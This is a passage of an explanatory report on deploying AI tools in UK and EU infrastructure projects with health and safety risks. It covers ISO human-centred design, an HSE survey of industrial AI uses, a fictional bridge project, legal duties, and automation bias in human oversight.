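# Human-centred AI deployment in infrastructure projects with health and safety implications

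## What human-centred AI means in infrastructure work

Human-centred AI deployment means choosing, designing and introducing artificial intelligence based on the tasks, abilities and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it. Infrastructure work means planning, building and running railways, roads, power networks, water systems and process plants. Engineers, site managers and control-room staff in these industries now use AI to draft risk assessments, check designs, read inspection images, monitor building sites and advise on operations. An AI output is anything these systems produce that staff may act on, such as a draft, calculation, recommendation or warning.

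A wrong AI output that nobody questions can injure someone. If an AI-drafted risk assessment leaves out a live cable, a worker may hit it while digging. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that British law requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work. That duty does not specify how people and AI should divide the work, which is mostly what the human-centred approach addresses.

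### The standard behind the phrase

"Human-centred" has a fairly exact source, though the term is used loosely: ISO 9241-210, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the design of interactive systems. The standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines human-centred design as a way of developing such systems that focuses on how people use them and applies knowledge from human factors to make them easier to use well.

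Human factors, also known as ergonomics, is the discipline that fits equipment, tasks and organisations to human abilities and limits. Flaig reports in *Automation for a safer world* that Sarah Sharples, chief scientific adviser at the UK Department for Transport, illustrated it in a 2024 lecture with the Kegworth air disaster. Forty-seven people died after the pilots shut down the working engine instead of the failed one. The pilots were experienced and believed they had shut down the correct engine. Human factors analysts found reasons for this belief in the cockpit design, the number of interruptions and alarms, and the pilots' understanding of how the aircraft worked.

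ISO chose the word "human" over "user" because a system also affects people who never operate it. Its definition of a user includes anyone who uses the system's output. A crew leader who works from an AI-drafted method statement (a step-by-step plan for doing a job safely) is therefore a user of that AI, even if only an engineer in the office typed anything into it. A worker under a crane who has never seen the document is also affected by it.

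The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) reproduces the full ISO text, including its six design principles, which place practical demands on anyone bringing AI into a project.

- Understand the work as people actually do it. The design team should know who does the job, to what end, with what resources and in what surroundings. The standard names a poor understanding of user needs as one of the major sources of system failure. A written procedure is rarely enough for this, and somebody has to go and watch.
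- Involve the users and the affected workers, actively and throughout. They can help with the design, supply information about the job or try out proposals, and they should reflect the real range of people who will use the system.
- Fit the system to the task. The team decides which parts of a job go to the machine and which to people by weighing what each does well, and the parts left to people should make sense to them as a whole job.
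- Test it with people, then change it and test again. Some requirements only come to light once users have a proposed solution in front of them, so the testing runs from early mock-ups to final acceptance and on into daily use.

Human-centred work does not guarantee safety. The standard's scope excludes detailed treatment of health and safety, and a note in it says that in safety-critical systems effectiveness can matter more than user preferences. Staff may like a tool that is dangerous, so a project also needs hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system or job could cause harm. The human-centred work supplies much of what the analysts need to know about how people will actually behave.

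### Why an approval step is not enough

Organisations often take the shortcut of having a member of staff approve the AI's draft or recommendation, and then describe this as human oversight.

The standard warns that designers who automate whatever the technology can do, and leave the remaining functions to people, are likely to end up with an ineffective design. Approval is very often one of these leftover functions. The approver has to catch mistakes in work without having done the thinking behind it, usually in less time than the work itself would have taken, because the tool was bought to save time. Sharples made a similar point in the lecture that Flaig reports, saying that organisations ask people to take responsibility for the outputs of technology brought in to do the job faster or more accurately, while those people lose skill and their understanding of how the whole system works.

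Even safety research projects can overlook the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that a technology will join. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous vehicles from a safety research programme at the University of York. Only one applied a method for studying the wider work system. In that project, researchers preparing an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service observed and interviewed staff before making recommendations. Another project, on how drivers take back control of a self-driving car, involved users in its evaluation and described its framework as human-centred, but Preston and colleagues did not think it earned the label because it considered only the driver and the algorithm. The count depends on the reviewers' judgement,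 since they applied their own definition after the fact, and it covers only one programme.

Defenders of approval are right that an AI tool should be compared with the present way of working, including its faults. Collis (2026), in *Engineering intelligence*, written for the infrastructure company Amey, argues that organisations overestimate the harm from one wrong AI-led decision and forget how many human decisions rest on little more than intuition. This supports using AI, but it does not show that the person who signs off the work at the end will catch the AI's mistakes.

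### AI uses from planning to maintenance

AI enters a project at every stage, and the person a mistake would hurt changes as the project goes on.

Planners can use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, to search old accident reports for trends and map where incidents cluster. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) records this among real industrial uses. Such a map can only show reported incidents. If a hazard was never reported, the project's budget and programme may allow nothing for it, which puts the worker who later meets it at risk.

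The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) describes a Californian firm that used AI in design to check 3D models of a utility's power structures for code compliance, structural integrity and real loads. The firm cut modelling time by up to 75% and avoided replacing poles unnecessarily. But if the software passed a pole that could not carry its load, a line worker could be hurt climbing it.

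During construction, cameras with image-recognition software check for missing protective equipment and for people inside exclusion zones. According to HSE's *Weekly Digest* (2026), moving vehicles killed 14 workers in 2024–25 across workplaces in general, not only building sites. If a camera misses someone on foot behind a reversing lorry, that person risks injury or death, and the driver who had come to rely on the alarm may suffer too.

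Once an asset is running, software has a more direct role in controlling it. In process plants, AI models adjust the fill limits of vessels and monitor for overpressure, and a bad limit endangers the operators on shift. In maintenance, drones photograph bridges, cranes and confined spaces, and software checks the images for defects. Collis argues that when a model flags a bridge for repair, only an experienced engineer can interpret the flag and approve a proportionate response. It is more worrying when the model fails to flag a bridge that needs repair, because no engineer is prompted to look at it and drivers and passengers keep using it.

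Sorting these tools by what staff receive from them is useful because the type of output affects what mistakes look like and how much time staff have to notice them.

Errors in documents produced by text generators can be hard to spot because the prose is fluent and nothing on the page shows what was left out. NEBOSH's *AI*, an article from the British safety examination board, features a practitioner who loaded about 150 sets of risk assessments and method statements into an assistant so that it could review new ones. The practitioner still goes back to the documents, because the tool may not have reviewed, for example, hot works (welding, cutting and the like) correctly even though the subject was there. That check depends on knowing what a good review would contain, but the reader usually has hours to do it.

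Image and sensor systems produce detections and alarms. They fail by missing something or raising a false alarm, and staff may have seconds to respond. One user in the study by Chambers and colleagues listed camera placement, blind spots, poor connectivity and duplicate detections among the difficulties, none of which would show up in a vendor's accuracy figure.

Operational advisers recommend an action to someone in charge of a live system, such as a railway controller or a plant operator. That person often has to act before knowing whether the advice is right, and may have no quick way to check it. Autonomous machines, such as the driverless quarry vehicles in the same study, pose a different problem because nobody accepts or rejects an output before they move.

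### What the HSE study found

That study by Chambers and colleagues, most of whom work in HSE's Science Division, gives the best single picture of industrial AI use in Britain. The cases came from HSE staff, who entered examples that they or their industry contacts knew about, and from an anonymous seven-question online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn. *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), an HSE bulletin sent out that September, asked readers for about 20 minutes of their time and for examples of AI in trial or in use. The researchers excluded 47 of the 294 entries because they were duplicates, complaints about AI or wish lists. This left 247 cases in 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey.

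Software then compared each free-text description with a description of each category and assigned the case to the closest match, or to none if nothing was close enough. The main shares were as follows.

| Use of AI | Share of the 247 cases |
|---|---|
| Writing or checking safety documents | 25.1% |
| Computer vision on site cameras | 10.1% |
| Driver monitoring | 9.3% |
| Drone inspections | 6.1% |
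| Producing training material | 5.3% |
| Predictive maintenance | 3.6% |
| Analysing incidents | 3.2% |

Safety documents were by far the largest identified use. One firm in the database reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI LLM, wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. The firm kept the tool away from high-risk operations and had managers analyse every draft, but it entered "N/A" for assurance, the evidence that a system works safely.

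The percentages are approximate, and the leading figure is no more precise than "about a quarter". The researchers checked 100 of the software's classifications and found 87% correct, give or take 6.6 points. Most of the failures were cases that described several uses and so ended up in no category. A second, broader sorting put 25.9% of cases under health and safety management as a whole, but documents, training material and incident analysis, which all belong under that heading, add up to 33.6% in the table.

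The sample is a more important limitation because respondents chose themselves, and Chambers and colleagues state that the cases do not represent industry statistically. Respondents were answering an appeal for examples of AI, so the study can show what kinds of use exist but not how many firms have them. The wording of the questions probably also helped put safety work near the top of the results. The opening question mentioned health and safety purposes first, and the next one gave hazard detection, risk prediction, safety training and health monitoring as examples.

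Most of the risks that respondents named were human ones. They feared that staff would rely too much on AI, grow less vigilant and eventually become deskilled, meaning unable to do or judge a task because a machine usually does it. They also mentioned stress under constant monitoring and alert fatigue, where operators disregard a real warning because so many sound. Their technical worries were assessments that overlook or underrate a hazard, flawed training data, security breaches and systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. These are opinions about what could go wrong, and the researchers did not count injuries. Other safety professionals share the main worry, over-reliance, which 65% named as a key risk in a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), a seller of safety software. HSE has since commissioned research on this. Its *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers in critical infrastructure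 and process industries to describe how AI shapes their safety decisions.

### How far AI has spread since

Newer surveys address the question that the HSE study could not answer, but their results appear at first to conflict. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 13% of UK construction businesses used AI in June 2026, compared with 58% in information and communication and about 35% of all businesses with ten or more employees. Plant & Civil Engineer's *AI Adoption in Construction Projects Surges* reports an Association for Project Management survey in which 75% of construction respondents said their organisation used AI in projects.

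Much of the gap comes from who answers the survey and what they count as AI use. ONS notes that estimates are higher when senior executives report on any AI use anywhere in the firm, and that larger firms use more AI. Staff also adopt tools on their own, and 55% of employees across the economy reported using AI for work or education. Project professionals probably use AI much more than the typical building firm, and designers may use it more still. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* reports a worldwide survey, commissioned by the engineering consultancy, in which 36% of engineers, architects and city planners relied on AI every day.

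The most helpful figures on depth of use come from RICS, the surveyors' professional body. Its *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) includes 1,883 construction responses from around the world, collected in the first quarter of the year. About two-thirds of respondents used AI in some part of their work, up from just over 50% a year earlier. But 39% were only running early pilots, 19% used it regularly in specific processes and about 4% used it widely. Respondents ranked safety management among the areas where AI mattered least, which is hard to reconcile with the HSE study and supports the suspicion that HSE's questions prompted people to mention safety uses. One respondent worried about newly qualified colleagues "blindly trusting" AI.

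Many firms are therefore still deciding how AI will fit into the job, and this is the easiest time to get it right. Oversight rules do not appear to be keeping up. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports a Berkeley Research Group survey in which construction lagged other industries on policies for human oversight of AI, although over two-thirds of the North American respondents had each invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years.

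### An invented bridge project

The following example, including its staff and three AI tools, is fictional, and shows how these tools are used on the same site. A contractor is replacing a worn-out road bridge over a working two-track railway. Trains keep running for most of the job, so the crew breaks out the old deck and lifts in the new beams at night and at weekends, when the railway closes the line. A gas main and power cables run through the old deck. Cranes, lorries and people on foot share a narrow compound beside the track.

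The site's safety engineer uses an LLM that drafts hazard lists and method statements from drawings, survey records and documents from earlier jobs. The engineer signs these documents and the crew works from them. In the compound and the lifting area, software connected to cameras sounds an alarm when somebody walks into the path of a vehicle or under a load. In the railway's control room, a third system advises the controllers, who decide how trains run when work or a fault disrupts the timetable. It recommends when to close and reopen the line and how fast trains should pass the site. Controllers can accept, change or reject the advice.

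In this invented case, a human-centred deployment could start with somebody following the safety engineer through a real hazard list and finding that most of the useful entries come from walking the site and phoning the railway and the gas company. The contractor might then use the LLM only to search old records, leave the walk and the phone calls to the engineer, and test the arrangement on a few past jobs with the engineer and the crew before anyone depends on it. If the contractor instead bought the tool, added a signature box for the engineer and called that oversight, the deployment would involve a human but would not be human-centred.

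Either way, staff have to judge when to believe the tools, and a few terms from human factors describe how that judgement goes wrong. The examples here use the same invented bridge.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, as when an engineer signs an LLM's draft that gives the wrong position for a gas main. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs, as when a lorry driver who has heard false alarms all morning ignores one triggered by a real person. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and overriding wrong ones. All three terms describe what a person did with an output, whatever the reason.

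One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, a controller hears by phone that workers are still on the track, sees the system recommend reopening the line, and assumes the caller's information is out of date. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known error rate warrants. The safety engineer knows from the trial that one draft in ten missed a hazard, but now reads only the first page because the last thirty drafts have been fine.

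The resulting mistakes can be errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, like the controller who reopens the line. They can also be errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a stack of beams blocks a site camera, a supervisor may take the lack of an alert to mean that the area behind the beams is clear when someone is standing there. An approval step could not catch that mistake, because the system produced nothing to approve.

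## Deciding which tasks AI may do and who answers for the result

A project team has to decide which tasks suit AI before it designs any approval step, because an approver cannot catch a warning that the AI failed to produce. A team that starts with the controls can easily write "a competent person will review the output" and find out later that this person has nothing to check the output against. British law, EU law and the engineering institutions' codes together require most of the steps below, although none of them sets out the whole procedure.

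### The decision in six steps

1. Describe the task. "Use AI for risk assessments" is too broad to judge, because searching old records for similar jobs and deciding which hazards this job has are different tasks. The description should cover what goes in, what comes out, who acts on it, how soon they act, and what staff will do when the tool is down.

2. State the worst credible harm, once for a wrong output and once for a missing one. At this stage the team assumes that nobody catches the mistake. A harm is credible if someone who knows the work can explain how it would happen, even if it has never happened on this site.

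3. Ask whether a person could detect the error in time, and by what independent means. Independent means come from somewhere other than the AI and the data it used, such as a trial hole, a hand calculation or a phone call to the gas company. A second LLM reading the same drawings will probably share any gap in them. "In time" means before anyone is exposed to the danger. If the answer is no, the team should either change the task until the answer is yes or make sure that nobody's safety depends on the output.

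4. Compare a method without AI. The comparison has to count the faults of the present method too, since tired engineers also forget hazards. Sometimes the older method is better at the dangerous part of the job and the AI is better at the tedious part, which is a reason to split the task.

5. Choose the controls. Safety practice ranks measures that remove a hazard above physical barriers, and barriers above measures that depend on somebody noticing and reacting. Human review of an AI output depends on noticing, so it is one of the weaker controls and should rarely be the only one. The team should also decide what will reopen the decision, such as a new version of the model or a change in the site layout.

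6. Name the person who accepts the result. That person needs the competence to judge it, the time to do so, the independent information from step 3, and the authority to reject the output without asking permission. If nobody has all of these, the team should go back to the first step instead of picking the most senior signature available.

### The bridge project's three tools

In the invented bridge project, the contractor and the railway take each of the three tools through these steps. All the details are fictional.

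| | LLM for hazard lists and method statements | Camera alarm in the compound | Control-room adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | The list omits the gas main and a breaker hits it | No alarm sounds for a person behind a reversing lorry | It advises reopening the line with a crew still on the track |
| Time to detect the error | Days | A second or two | Seconds to minutes |
| Independent means | Gas company records, trial holes, a site walk | None that the driver can count on | A call from the person in charge of the track work |
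| Method without AI | The engineer compiles the list from records and site visits | Barriers, separate routes and a traffic marshal | Controllers follow written rules and take calls |
| Decision | The tool may add hazards but never remove them | The alarm is an extra layer behind the barriers | The tool advises on the timetable but not on whether the track is clear |
| Who accepts | The safety engineer, for each document | The project manager, for the whole arrangement | The controller, for each timetable change |

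The answers differ for the three tools because of how much time people have and what else they can look at. Severity does not explain the difference, since all three could contribute to a death.

Review can work here because the safety engineer has days to do it and there is good evidence about the gas main outside the LLM, provided the engineer checks the draft against the gas company's records and the trial holes rather than just rereading it. If the tool suggests a hazard that doesn't exist, the engineer loses a few minutes, but if a real hazard drops off the list, someone could die. So the LLM may search past jobs and propose additions, but only the engineer may delete an entry. This keeps most of the benefit, because the search can still find old accident records that the engineer has never seen.

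Nobody can review the camera alarm in this way. A driver who hears nothing cannot tell whether the path is clear or the lens is blocked, and a second is too short to find out. The answer at step 3 is therefore no, and the contractor has to arrange the compound so that nobody's safety depends on the alarm. Barriers separate the walkway from the lorry route, a one-way loop removes most of the reversing, and a marshal controls the rest. The alarm is still worth having because crews move barriers to take deliveries. The project manager accepts the whole arrangement, because asking the driver to "accept" each silence would make no sense. If somebody later proposes removing the marshal to save money because the cameras cover that corner, the manager has to make the whole decision again.

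The control-room adviser's tasks need different rules. Controllers cannot see the track, and the only good evidence that it is clear is confirmation from the person in charge of the work there. The method without AI already includes that confirmation and the software cannot improve on it, so the railway blocks any recommendation to reopen the line until the controller has logged the call. The software can recommend closing the line without this check, because an unnecessary closure mostly causes delay. Controllers still follow their existing rule to stop trains on any report of danger, whether or not the system has reacted. Engineers set a maximum speed in advance for trains passing the site. The software can recommend a lower speed but cannot display a higher one, which protects the crew even when the controller is too busy to question a number.

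### British law

Most of the law that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets goals and leaves employers to choose the methods. HSE therefore treats the Act as covering AI like any other technology. It published this position in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Office of Rail and Road, which has its own AI action plan, enforces the same Act on the working railway.

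The central test is whether an employer has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal took these words to mean weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may stop only when these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, the accused employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so it helps to have a written record of the alternatives the team considered. The comparison with non-AI methods therefore matters legally. If a row of barriers would have kept people away from the lorries at modest cost, a contractor could hardly defend relying on cameras by showing that the cameras were accurate.

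HSE says the central principle of health and safety law is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. For a new AI tool, that is usually the organisation that introduced it, though suppliers also have duties, and HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery. The risk assessment must include cyber security threats. HSE's statement gives no accuracy threshold or list of suitable tasks. HSE is contributing to benchmarks and plans guidance on how the law applies to AI as part of its work for 2026/27. For now, each duty holder (the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk) therefore has to make and defend its own judgement.

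Construction has more specific rules on competence. Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2015), designers and contractors must have the skills, knowledge and experience, and organisations must also have the "organisational capability", to fulfil their role in a way that secures the health and safety of anyone the project affects. A designer or contractor who does not meet this requirement must not accept the appointment.

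Buying software does not obviously help a firm pass this test. A firm that can use an LLM to design temporary works (props, platforms and other structures needed only during construction) would struggle to show that it had the knowledge and experience if nobody there could tell whether the design was sound. The regulations also require designers to eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and contractors to plan, manage and monitor their own work. All these duties belong to people and organisations, and the regulations provide no way to transfer them to a tool.

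According to HSE's *Are you a designer?*, designers' duties apply on every project, start once the designer has been appointed and begins work on a design that someone may build from, and often continue into the construction phase. If an engineer on the invented site asks an LLM how to alter a lifting bracket and the crew then welds the alteration, the engineer has designed something and has a designer's duties.

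When a project involves more than one contractor, the client appoints a principal designer. HSE's *Are you a principal designer?* describes this as the person or organisation that leads on planning, managing, monitoring and coordinating health and safety before construction starts. This makes the principal designer well placed to run the six steps for any tool the design team uses. The principal contractor has the matching role during construction and could run them for the site cameras.

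### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act matters to contractors who work in both Britain and the EU, and to suppliers who sell the same product in both markets, although it does not govern building sites in Britain. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include regulated products, such as lifts, machinery and rail systems, and the safety components inside them.

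An AI system falls into the high-risk infrastructure group only if it meets three conditions, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on draft guidelines that the European Commission opened for comment until 23 June 2026. The supplier must intend the system as a safety component, it must be used in one of the listed sectors, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities give to operators of essential services. The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at a neighbouring one, even though a burst main would do the same damage in both places.

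The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control are excluded, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier should therefore not be able to avoid this classification by selling a risky product as an efficiency tool.

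The European Commission's draft examples are harder to apply. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, because if the system fails, people may be on a bridge when it collapses. Predictive maintenance is not high-risk where it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure runs safely without it. These two examples are easy enough to tell apart, but the electricity examples are not. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown is high-risk, while one that warns the control centre of an impending outage is not, because the warning is only one of several safeguards, the operator decides what to do, and a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

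That last reason deals only with errors of commission. An operator who has come to rely on the warnings may also miss an outage that the system failed to predict. The other safeguards help only while staff keep using them. The reason is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same guidelines. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act.

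For systems that are high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
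- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

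These two articles cover much of steps 5 and 6 but are weak on step 3. A controller who knows about automation bias may still lack a second source of information or enough time to think. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and dealing poorly with design and working context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls most of that context, including staffing, workload and the controller's other duties. Article 26 does require "necessary support", but how much this helps will depend largely on whether regulators interpret it to include time and independent evidence.

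The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed all these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the infrastructure group, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator that installs an infrastructure system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these oversight duties.

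Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to rail products, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's rail legislation. The Omnibus put machinery in the same position. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 but not necessarily Article 26, so ordinary workplace safety law would govern the employer's part in oversight.

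If the invented bridge were in an EU country, the Act's oversight duties might not apply to any of its three tools. The LLM drafts construction documents, which is not part of running a listed service. The control-room adviser serves a railway, and railways are not on the infrastructure list. A collision alarm fitted to a lorry or crane would probably fall under product rules. Addleshaw Goddard lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour among the Act's employment uses, so the site cameras would probably become high-risk if a contractor used the footage to score individual workers, but that has nothing to do with collisions. A team that asked only whether its tools were legally "high-risk" could overlook all three of the deaths that the bridge project has to prevent.

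### Australian workplace rules

Australian regulators start from much the same position as HSE. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, accepts that AI can bring new risks but says the process for managing them is the same as for any workplace hazard. Its guidance is more explicit about designers of AI products, who must decide the intended use, functions and limitations, identify hazards, and assess and control the risks. They must also tell the businesses using their products about the hazards they found and any action needed to control them. A contractor in any country could ask a supplier for that information before attempting step 2.

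New South Wales has gone further by putting AI into its safety statute. According to the state regulator SafeWork NSW, an amending Act that received assent on 18 February 2026 makes clear that a business's duty of care extends to "digital work systems", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Only the provisions connected with preparing guidelines on a new workplace entry power took effect at once. The rest will not start until those guidelines are published. The amendment may change little in practice, since the law firm Mallesons reports that many commentators thought the existing duty was already broad enough. The firm also quotes a speech on the bill in which the speaker said that managers are responsible for the human impact if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm and this causes harm.

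### What the engineering institutions require

Professional bodies add duties that individual engineers carry from job to job, though the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* is mainly about how firms should organise themselves. It advises them to write an AI policy and share it with clients, name a person responsible for AI, assess the risks at planned intervals, and plan when to retire each tool. For example, a firm may have to retire a tool built around the current Eurocodes (the European structural design standards) when the second generation takes effect. Many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and the guidance prompts firms to consider whether design done with AI would meet that requirement.

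The guidance suggests keeping certain AI tools off nationally critical infrastructure, including rail bridges, main road bridges, power stations and hospitals. The stated reason is security, not doubt about whether AI is reliable enough to help design such structures. A firm that gathers its past projects in one database gives hackers a single target, and criminals could use the layout of a sensitive building. The Institution's *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* softens the advice to avoiding sensitive projects "unless properly secured".

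For the hypothetical bridge over a railway, the suggestion is a good reason to ask where the LLM's supplier stores the drawings, but it doesn't address the risk that the LLM will miss the gas main. The guidance recommends review by a senior engineer to catch design errors, which helps only if the engineer has something independent to check the design against.

The same guidance is stronger on what to do after a failure. The Institution of Structural Engineers wants firms to have ways to report concerns, possibly anonymously, to shut down an unsafe tool, and to trace other projects that may contain the same error. On the bridge job, an engineer might discover that the LLM skips handwritten notes on scanned drawings. The contractor would then need to find every document the tool had drafted from scans, including those for finished jobs, and it can do that only if somebody kept a record of where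 the tool was used.

The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) *Code of Professional Conduct* (2004, last amended 24 March 2026) binds members wherever they practise. Its guidance notes now include the rule that accountability "cannot be delegated to technologies such as artificial intelligence". Members must disclose how much they use AI. Those who interpret data from AI must understand the technology's limits and risks, and those who supervise others must pay particular attention to AI-assisted work.

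Two of the code's requirements closely match the six steps. Members may use AI only where they can justify it and it serves the public, suits the level of risk and offers clear advantages over other methods. This makes the comparison in step 4 a professional duty. Members must also have the expertise to oversee effectively the work for which they are accountable. Members who depart from the guidance notes are likely to breach the rules, and the Institution can discipline them for that. The surveyors' body RICS has a separate AI standard for its members.

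Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, gives similar advice. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, states that the authority to sign off work is personal and cannot be delegated to a tool. It advises engineers to approve only work they understand well enough to justify from evidence, standards and engineering principles. The note matches controls to three levels of risk. Tidying text or summarising non-critical information needs a basic review. A technical summary or preliminary analysis needs checking by a competent engineer against known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, compliance or formal sign-off needs formal verification, traceable sources and an independent review.

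These levels are a sensible starting point, but someone has to assign each task to a level before seeing what the AI produces. Condensing a 60-page ground survey into two pages could be classed as a low-risk summary, even though the AI might leave out the line about a gas main. Asking what happens if the output leaves something out would move the task to the highest level.

### Responsibility without the means to detect the error

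ICE and Cortis et al. insist that the engineer remains responsible, and there are good reasons for this rule. Without it, the contractor could blame the supplier, the supplier could cite its terms of use, and the reviewer could blame the software. A named engineer has a personal reason to check documents carefully and reject bad ones. Engineers are also used to answering for work they did not do themselves, and in its code ICE expects supervisors to accept responsibility for the work of the people they supervise.

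Supervising AI is only partly like supervising people. A senior engineer can ask a junior where a number came from and learns over the months which mistakes that junior tends to make. Cortis and colleagues themselves warn that users cannot always see the limits of AI systems.

The more serious objection is that a signature can move the blame to someone who had no real chance of preventing the harm. Suppose the invented contractor gives its safety engineer forty AI-drafted method statements to sign on a Friday afternoon, with no access to the gas company's records. The engineer signs them, but one gives the wrong location for the gas main and a worker dies. The contractor has saved several days of work, while the engineer could be blamed for the death. Investigators who stopped at the signature would also miss the shortage of time and the missing records, which are the two things most worth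 changing. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes the broader complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that an engineer who may approve only what they understand should have refused to sign, because forty documents clearly cannot be reviewed in an afternoon. On this reading, the rule protects engineers by giving them grounds to refuse. It works less well when people cannot detect the error in time. The lorry driver has nothing to refuse when an alarm fails to sound, and a controller with twenty seconds to act cannot check the advice first. Drivers and controllers also may not belong to an institution whose code would support them. Even for engineers, a right to refuse is worth little if using it puts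 their job at risk.

The argument rests on hypothetical accidents, and nobody in this debate has shown from real ones how often the last person to sign takes the blame. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (2025), which its authors believe to be the first study devoted to the ethics of AI in that field, uses eight fictional cases, one of them about who is accountable when AI monitors the condition of a structure.

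The law places duties on organisations as well as on the engineer who checks an AI system's output. Employees in Britain must take reasonable care, but the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts the main duties on employers, and the construction regulations require capable organisations as well as skilled individuals. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give the people who oversee AI systems authority and support. It is therefore fair to hold the engineer responsible for a particular output if they had the time, evidence and power to reject it. If any of these was missing, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever decided that the work could go ahead without it.

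A project can do this by recording two names for each tool, the person who accepts its outputs and the manager who decided to rely on it under stated conditions. In the invented bridge example, the safety engineer answers for the hazard list because the engineer has several days to review it, along with the gas company's records and the trial holes. The project manager answers for providing those conditions. If the manager later cuts the review to one afternoon, there is a record of who made that decision and when.

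## Finding where staff are likely to accept wrong AI advice

Engineers can accept wrong AI advice even when they have the time, evidence and authority to reject it. The causes are mostly features of the job, such as what other tasks need the engineer's attention and how often the AI is wrong, rather than carelessness. A project team can therefore often predict where staff will accept wrong advice.

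### Why watching a machine is hard

The problem is older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

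Bainbridge also drew on vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants use alarms to address this, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are.

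The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, so it fits a railway controller better than an engineer reading a draft at a desk. But the engineer shares the other difficulty, because an LLM can search more old accident records than any reviewer could read.

Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap, because both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and people look less at the automated task, because it seems to be working, and more at their manual tasks. For example, a controller whose screen looks normal will answer a ringing phone, which is the right choice on nearly every shift. The review found complacency in experts as well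 as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

An inspector can also look directly at damage without recognising it. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) tracked the gaze of eight graduate students in structural engineering during an inspection task. To allow for such misses, the researchers had to count the defects a student looked at separately from those the student photographed. The study was very small and did not test AI advice, but it gives good reason not to treat a record that someone opened an image as proof that they judged it.

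### The founding experiments

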